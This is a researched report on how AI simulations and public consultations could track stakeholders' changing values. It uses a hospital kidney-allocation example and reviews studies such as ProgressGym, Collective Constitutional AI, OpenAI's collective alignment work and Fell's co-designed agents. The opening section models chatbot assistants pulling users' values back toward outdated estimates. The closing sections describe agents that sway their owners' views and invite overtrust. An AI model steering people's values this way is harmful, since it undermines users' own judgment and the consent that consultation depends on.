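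The delay can spread to institutions. In one extension of the simulation, conditions partly follow the population's values, as laws may follow public opinion. If conditions follow values at the same rate as people adapt (0.05), society changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would set. With the default assistant, it changes at a third of the pace set by outside forces alone, and with an assistant whose α is 0.5, at a seventh.

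Another extension gives every assistant the developer's fixed values, such as a constitution, which draws different groups toward the same point. Suppose two groups that never meet live in conditions that call for values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If assistants learn from the developer's values as fast as from their users, and other settings are left at their defaults, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5.

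### What the finding depends on

The main result follows almost directly from the equations. The assistant's picture of the person always lags behind the person, so any pull toward that picture must slow the person's change. The researchers prove that, under steady change, a stronger pull always increases the total error. An assistant that told people about new facts, or asked whether their old priorities still made sense, would need a different equation. Experiments with real people have found that chatbots can move opinions to new positions, which the simulated assistant can't do.

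The model also treats adapting to conditions as good. The researchers acknowledge that if conditions started to reward people for ignoring others' rights, an assistant that slowed this adaptation might protect people. Everyone in the model has an assistant with the same settings. Nobody dies or reaches adulthood, so the model leaves out generational replacement.

Faster learning is also less certain to help than the table suggests. The simulated assistant observes people's values directly, but a real one that learned very fast would also respond to noise in their answers. The researchers warn that rapid updates could make a system oscillate.

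They also tried weakening the assistant's pull whenever a person's values were far from what conditions required. Without also speeding up the assistant's learning, its estimate of the person's values stayed near the old ones and later pulled the person back. Making both changes worked better. But either change requires knowing E, and nobody can observe which values would serve people best, so a real system would have to rely on a substitute.

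The model predicts that, after a new law, stakeholders who use the hospital's chatbot will change their answers more slowly than a randomly chosen group without it. The hospital can check this with real people. If the prediction fails, the model describes the chatbot's influence poorly.

### Rehearsing an evacuation

Simulations can also help the people who have to carry out a plan. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The five core participants were senior staff responsible for disaster recovery and the university's reputation, a director of social media, and two preparedness specialists. They usually improved the previous year's plans through discussion, without simulations.

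The researchers built five versions. In the final system, GPT-4.1 decided what each simulated person would do and write, while fixed rules controlled how they moved.

| Version | Simulated people | Situation | Team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students react online to a lockdown announcement | An important problem, but no way to check the results |
| 2 | 500 | Students leave a simplified stadium at graduation | Aisles, volunteers and disabled people are missing |
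| 3 | 3,000 | The real stadium, with volunteers and people who move slowly | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | About 13,000 | Families added after the researchers watched a real graduation | Matched the usual exit of about 20 minutes |
| 5 | About 13,000 | Severe weather and bomb threats under different procedures | Adopted two changes and began to review a third |

The team dismissed the online simulation because much of the real communication happens in private channels, so they had nothing to compare it with. They could check the graduation simulation because graduation takes place every year and they know what it looks like. Once that simulation reproduced an ordinary exit, they were willing to use it to think about emergencies.

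Errors in the early versions helped specialists notice what was missing. When all the simulated students moved at the same speed, a specialist asked about people with disabilities. When the students left without their families, another pointed out that each graduate might have at least two relatives there. A colleague added that families would meet at landmarks such as the goal post. These points about families had not come up when the researchers first discussed what the simulation should include. A flawed simulation can therefore elicit considerations that earlier discussion missed. A hospital could show surgeons and patients a simulated year of kidney allocation and ask what looks wrong.

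The results also had to bear on decisions the team could make. In the severe-weather simulation, opening an unused exit cut the time to evacuate 80 percent of people by 23 percent, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The proposal to open the exit went to a feasibility review. The team adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency and training for volunteers to direct distant groups as well as nearby ones. The team had less freedom to act on the bomb-threat results because the police take command in such cases.

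The simulation's match with an ordinary exit is weak evidence that it would predict an emergency correctly. Two simulations could both reproduce the usual 20 minutes but give different results for a bomb threat, if frightened people look for their families first in one and run to the nearest exit in the other. Similarly, language models that predicted stable opinions well have done badly when opinion changed. Li and colleagues show how one team came to trust a simulation, but they didn't test whether the trust was justified or whether the new procedures would make anyone safer. They also didn't compare their system with a conventional crowd simulation, which might have identified the same exit.

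### Following and predicting moral change

Moral change can take centuries, so researchers can't check a simulation of it against next year's events, but they can give an AI the values of one century and test it on the next. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected texts written between 1221 and 2022 and trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on each century's texts to stand in for the people of nine centuries. They used 5,104 questions to give each model a profile of 19 scores, covering moral rules such as not deceiving, values such as loyalty, and general worldviews.

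They set three tasks:

- In the Follow task, an AI receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match that century's profile.
- In the Predict task, it receives the same information, but matching later centuries earns more.
- In the Coevolve task, the AI's outputs also help train the stand-in for people, and the score depends on how closely the stand-in's values come to match those of later centuries.

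The simplest method trained the AI on the current century's preferences. The alternatives extrapolated the trend from earlier centuries and trained the AI on the resulting preferences. The researchers combined these methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with direct preference optimization (DPO). The ranges show the scores from these combinations.

| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
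|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 3.6–7.0 | 16.8–31.7 | 36.7–38.6 |
| First-order extrapolation | 0.6–6.9 | 5.1–31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 2.6–6.8 | 18.1–30.1 | 39.0 |

The extrapolation methods showed no clear advantage at prediction, since the best Predict score came from training on current preferences. The training technique mattered more. DPO did better than reinforcement learning in 13 of 15 comparisons, and in two Coevolve runs reinforcement learning damaged the AI so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and use them only to suggest hypotheses.

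The scores are also hard to interpret. Each one is a sum of cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two profiles and equal 1 for a perfect match. Suppose one century scores 0.6 on loyalty and 0.4 on honesty, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. They have opposite priorities, but their similarity is 0.92. The best Follow score, 7.0, averages about 0.88 per century. The published results include no score for an AI that never updated, so we can't tell how much of the 7.0 came from following the changes.

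The models that stood in for people were weak too. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before any medieval text, and another language model had translated the old sources into modern English. The researchers report that their historical models had limited ability to reflect past trends in values. The texts were also overwhelmingly in English.

The Predict task counts movement toward later values as progress, although the researchers say they make no assumptions about the direction of progress. An AI would also earn points for predicting a view that spread for centuries and was wrong, so even a perfect score would leave open whether the values it predicted were good ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers increasingly see progress as possible but local, open-ended and far from linear. A model's prediction that people will hold a value in 2100 is not enough reason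 for a hospital to adopt it today.

This work has had few direct successors. A 2026 survey by Cai and colleagues still uses the formal model from *ProgressGym* to describe how an AI could adapt to changing values. Researchers have since trained models only on old text, which avoids the problem of modern knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that one purpose of such models is to test whether they can predict ideas or social changes from after their cutoff date. Its own experiment, with 240 participants, instead studied how talking to a model trained on text from before 1930 affects people today.

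A stricter test would be to ask such a model how Americans would answer the General Social Survey in 1972 and compare its predictions with the real answers. The model's starting point would still be uncertain, because hardly any opinion surveys exist from before 1930.

### Finding unclear questions before people see them

The hospital can also use simulated respondents to test its questions. Suppose it asks how much a patient's dependents should count. One respondent thinks of young children and another of an elderly mother, and both answer 7 out of 10. If the state later improves care for the elderly, the second answer may fall while the first stays the same, and the hospital could mistake this for less concern about children.

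*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such problems. It creates 50 simulated respondents with different backgrounds and records the reasoning each one produces before answering. Another language model then looks for conflicting interpretations and suggests new wording. One question in a test survey asked how often people had seen content made with AI in the past month. A simulated respondent who knew little about AI answered "not sure", and one who knew a lot answered "often". Both based their answers on how well they could recognize such content, which the question wasn't meant to measure.

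The researchers compared the tool with a pilot study of six paid participants and with a language model that reviewed the survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated each criticism from 0 to 3.

| Source of criticism | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents | 2.44 |
| Language model without simulation | 2.31 |
| Paid participants | 1.53 |

The small difference between the two AI methods wasn't statistically significant, but the simulation led to 49 important criticisms that the plain review missed, while the plain review made 11 that the simulation missed. Some of this advantage may not come from simulation, because the tool wrote its criticisms with a newer version of Claude than the plain review used.

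Twelve researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. One, who surveys women in Ethiopia, learned that her questionnaire asked women without a phone whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. Her team had already found similar problems in the field. Another complained that the simulated Indians seemed to come from the 1980s, but still found the criticisms useful. Unrealistic respondents can still reveal real problems, because a question with two plausible readings is unclear no matter who points it out. But if the tool finds nothing wrong, real stakeholders may still read a question in a way that no simulated respondent did.

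The participants also rejected many of the suggestions, sometimes because adopting them would have made a survey too long. A hospital that tracks values over time has another reason to be careful about revising its questions, since new wording can change people's answers. It should test its questions before the first survey if it can. If it finds a flaw later, it can show the old wording to a random half of respondents and the new wording to the other half. If 50 percent say yes to the old question and 44 percent to the new one, the hospital should attribute about 6 points of any drop since the last survey to the wording.

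## How do AI developers consult the public, and could simulation replace it?

Unlike a hospital, which can list most of its stakeholders and write to them, the developer of a widely used chatbot has no list of its stakeholders, who live all over the world. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless asked samples of the public how their models should behave. Both have worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that tries to bring public input into AI development.

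### Voting on rules

In one of the first experiments in consulting the public, in June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the US public to rank their concerns about AI. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes this as a pilot whose results would inform how developers test models and decide whether to release them.

Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked people what rules an AI chatbot should follow, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a sample of about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants were asked to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and used the voting platform Polis to vote on existing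 rules or add their own.

The organizers turned statements with wide support into a public constitution. Anthropic then trained a new model on it by having a model judge answers against the written principles. The public agreed with parts of Anthropic's in-house constitution and differed on others. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the resulting model showed less social bias than a baseline model and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. These results are encouraging for the method, but they don't show that the participants would have approved of the model's answers. People who vote for a rule such as "be impartial" may disagree about which answer to a particular question is impartial.

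### Ranking answers

OpenAI asked people about answers instead of rules. It wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their native language.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. Three of the answers represented different opinions on how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A language model also ranked the answers, according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most often on political content,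 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure doesn't measure agreement with the Model Spec alone. Developers had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so it may have favored popular answers even where the document was vague. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that a different ranking model could interpret the same text differently.

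OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the text, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote proposals, and a language model checked whether people's explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response if there were many more participants.

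OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report the same outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. It didn't adopt two other changes that many participants favored. It rejected political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass manipulation, and postponed allowing erotica for adults until it had better safeguards.

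OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. The participants had judged single answers, and an answer that is harmless once may be dangerous when a system sends millions of versions of it. But nobody presented this argument to the participants to see if it changed their minds. OpenAI also didn't show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure the new rule is what they meant. A hospital could avoid both problems by showing its respondents the draft rule, how it would apply to a few cases, and the main argument against it.

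### Asking what lies behind a ranking

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used another part of the 2025 data. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context.

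An answer's score adds up the criteria it satisfies:

Contribution of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest score an answer could get. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 contributes 10 points (5 × 2), as much as one rated at 10 only by the person who suggested it. Participants never saw each other's suggestions, so each suggestion has just that one rating. The formula keeps unusual concerns from disappearing, but it gives one person's idea substantial weight before anyone else has considered it. A second version of the dataset keeps at most four popular, compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues note that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

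To test the scores, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. A given participant preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores agreed with the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs of answers, so they are a better guide to the average opinion than to any one person's.

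The study wasn't designed to test whether the 685 people who came back had changed their values or answered inconsistently. For requests they had seen before, they ranked the old favorite against two new versions of it, so nobody compared the same two answers twice. Repeating one old pair for each person would have added little work and shown how often people reversed their rankings.

### Asking every two months

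The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues come closest to tracking stakeholders' values as situations change. The project launched them in February 2025 and holds a round every two months. It describes one round as a stratified sample of about 1,000 people from around 70 countries. The project recruits participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes on another platform answering and discussing questions. According to *Global Dialogues*, each round combines new scenarios and questions from partner organizations with a core set of questions meant to be asked every time.

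One repeated question was whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports three rounds between March and August 2025, with agreement slightly higher each time. This may be a real trend, but even if opinion hadn't changed, three rounds would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. With 1,000 people per round and agreement near 37 percent, a difference between two rounds has to exceed about 4 percentage points to be statistically significant.

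The Collective Intelligence Project's published summaries are also hard to compare. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 percent agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives, and that 58 percent trusted chatbots more than those representatives. *Democracy and AI* gives 58 percent as the share who thought AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure may come from another version of the question, or it may be the trust figure reported by mistake. A reader who took both summaries at face value could infer a 21-point change that never happened. The project publishes its data, so researchers can check the wording and calculate trends themselves.

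The effect on AI systems is less clear than for the other two exercises. The project lists Meta, Cohere and the UK and US AI safety institutes among those that used the results, for example to decide what to evaluate. It also runs Weval, which turns public priorities into tests for language models. In one case, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with more than 70 percent agreement across the groups. The project reports that Weval's tests influenced how developers adjusted and released models, but doesn't identify the changes.

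### Snapshots and tracking

| Exercise | Same questions again? | Same people again? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | No | No | Opinions about rules in 2023 |
| OpenAI's 2025 study and CoVal | No, new answers to some old requests | 685 of them | Two snapshots of different choices |
| Global Dialogues | Some of them, every two months | Panels planned for 2026 | Shifts in average attitudes to AI |

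So far, only the Global Dialogues can track change over time, and they mostly track people's experience of AI and trust in it. These attitudes matter to developers, but they aren't values in the general sense. Someone may come to trust chatbots more because the chatbots have improved, even if that person's values haven't changed. Each round also draws a new sample, so only the planned panels could show whether individuals changed their minds.

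OpenAI revises its Model Spec far more regularly than it surveys the public about it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. Sources of changes include public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, and that some of this feedback came through online forms and published criticism. Such feedback can alert OpenAI to a problem quickly, but it comes only from people who choose to give it, so an increase in complaints may only mean that a different group has started to complain.

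### Why an accurate simulation would not be participation

If a language model could predict exactly how every stakeholder would answer the hospital's questions, the hospital could save the cost of a survey. That would be enough if the only purpose of consulting people were to learn what they think. But people may also have a claim to take part in decisions that affect them, and no prediction can satisfy that claim. An accurate election forecast, for example, doesn't give the predicted winner the right to govern.

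A hospital that simulates patients without asking them lacks their consent. A patient who filled in a questionnaire about diet might object to the hospital using the answers to infer their view on who should get a kidney. People who are simulated also can't object to the question. A real respondent asked to weigh years of life against having children can say that waiting time matters more, or that the hospital shouldn't rank patients by their families at all. A simulated respondent could produce the same objection, but the hospital can delete it or change the prompt without anyone complaining.

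Stakeholders also don't get to deliberate when they are simulated. Simulated patients can exchange arguments, but the real patients learn nothing from the exchange and have no chance to persuade anybody. Finally, a person who took part in a consultation knows what the hospital asked and can protest if it ignores the answer. Someone who was only simulated may not know that the hospital claims their support. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) summarizes earlier research warning that simulated participants create an illusion of public involvement while real stakeholders go unheard.

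Real consultations fall short of this standard too. OpenAI's participants could explain their views but not deliberate with each other, see the final proposals or overrule the company. Fell also cites the criticism that some consultations are "participation washing", which makes a product look democratic without giving people real influence. The Collective Intelligence Project tries to reduce this risk by asking organizations to commit in advance to considering the results. Participants can cite that commitment later, though it doesn't oblige the organization to follow their advice.

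### What consultation costs

Consultation also leaves people out. OpenAI excluded everyone who couldn't read English, and an online recruitment platform reaches only people who have joined it. Survey questions can exclude people too. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and reflected on a pilot survey in six countries. It found that the design of such surveys is prone to Western assumptions, including about which ethical concepts matter. For example, a respondent who thinks about organ donation mainly as a duty to family may find no suitable answer in a survey about individual rights.

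Simulation can't easily make up for the people whom consultation misses, because they are often the ones a simulation is most likely to get wrong. Anyone can ask a language model to answer as a farmer who has never been online, but there is little text by such farmers for it to learn from, and few survey answers to check it against. In earlier tests, simulated respondents were much less accurate across 63 countries than in the United States.

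A stronger objection is that consultation is slow. OpenAI based its 2025 study on the February version of the Model Spec and published the results at the end of August. By then it had changed how its models handled safety, so some of the answers participants had judged were out of date. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behavior no more than three months ahead. A six-month consultation is too slow for that schedule and would be useless to a hospital that has to respond to a sudden shortage of donors.

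Much of that delay could be avoided while still asking people. Prolific, which has a commercial interest, says it delivered complete data for a Global Dialogue in "weeks, not months". Agnew, the research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that public input must be fast and easy to affect AI development. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) suggests using AI to collect and combine the views of far more people than was possible before. This would speed up consultation, with people still providing the answers.

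When there isn't time for even a quick survey, a simulation may be better than a guess by a few managers. But the most urgent decisions often arise in new situations, where simulated respondents are least reliable. The hospital could use a simulation to choose a temporary rule, announce that it has done so, and set a date by which it will consult real stakeholders and drop the rule if they reject it. Dropping the rule later wouldn't help patients who lost a kidney in the meantime, so the hospital should use simulation this way only in emergencies.

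The Collective Intelligence Project combines consultation and simulation in another way. It uses people's answers from the Global Dialogues to test how well language models used as digital twins represent particular groups. This keeps real people involved, but only as long as the project continues to ask them.

### Agents that people help to design

People could also help to build their own simulated respondents. They would know about the simulation, could correct it, and could refuse to let anybody use it. Fell tested this with 12 people in the UK in a July 2026 study of home energy use. He had first surveyed 112 people on Prolific and invited 36 of them, chosen for variety in age, gender, experience with AI and technology at home.

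Each participant filled in a survey on their values, personality, home and attitudes. GPT-5 turned the answers into a short description of the person, which the researchers used to build an agent that answered on their behalf. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, answered three questions about energy policy or services, and then saw the agent's answers to the same questions. If the two sets of answers differed too much, the researchers updated the description with what the participant had said and ran the agent again.

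Participants often toned down flattering statements about themselves. One who was described as environmentally responsible replied that "whether I really am is another matter". They also added things the survey had missed, such as a health condition that made it unsafe to turn the heating down. By the end, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed.

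The participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Some agents matched their person in every scenario, while others took the opposite side in nearly all of them. There was only one direct clash between strong support and strong opposition. But the agents resembled each other much more than the people did, took strong positions more often, and never chose the neutral option, although people sometimes did.

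One scenario was a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the person opposed the proposal and the agent supported it. People worried that they might need the car urgently, while the agents focused on the benefits for the power grid. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents had no personal details about it and relied on general principles.

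No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent. Suppose 60 of a hospital's 100 patients want to give parents priority, and all 100 agents favor it. Those 60 patients will find that their agent agrees with them and may conclude that it represents them well, even though it would have given the same answer for anyone. In Fell's small sample, agents also did best on questions where people agreed with each other, which is where a personal description matters least.

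### Trust that grows with taking part

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and suggests several reasons why participants may trust their agents too much. Participants had seen only a few tests, and the interviewer had helped to correct the worst failures. People tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate, and to value things they helped to make. They may also like an agent that sounds more considerate than they are. One participant supported attaching a condition to cheaper energy for poor households because it would discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard it would be for such households to change their habits, and the participant said the agent had captured everything they wanted.

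Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their view. This can help, as when a participant who opposed automatic control of appliances realized that their real objection was to control by an outside company. But it means that an agent and a person can come to agree because the person's view changed. A hospital that checked its agents only by asking patients whether they approved would count this as success. The high satisfaction ratings for Moral Graph Elicitation have the same weakness.

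The study can't show that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group. Someone who received a finished agent without an interview might have trusted it just as much. A larger study could randomly assign people to design their agent or only read about it, and compare their trust with the agent's accuracy. The sample was also very small, all the agents used one language model, and most participants had no settled views on the topic. Participants didn't answer the new questions twice, so the normal variation in people's answers from one time to the next could explain some of the mismatches. That variation is less likely to explain the agents' similarity or errors that all went in one direction.

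Overtrust also weakens the consent this approach is supposed to provide. Most participants were comfortable with researchers, companies and the government using their agents in the future, and most preferred to give general permission, with notice of each use and a chance to opt out. They gave these answers without knowing how their agents had done on the new scenarios. Once an owner had given permission, researchers could keep using the agent without involving the owner, even if the owner's views had changed.

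Fell suggests telling people where their agent hasn't been tested, letting it act only where it has proved accurate, or presenting it as an adviser rather than a copy of the person. Participants wanted an agent that gave advice and asked before acting, at least at first. A hospital could also show patients how their agent's answers compare with those of other patients' agents, and ask them to answer some new questions themselves before they renew their permission.
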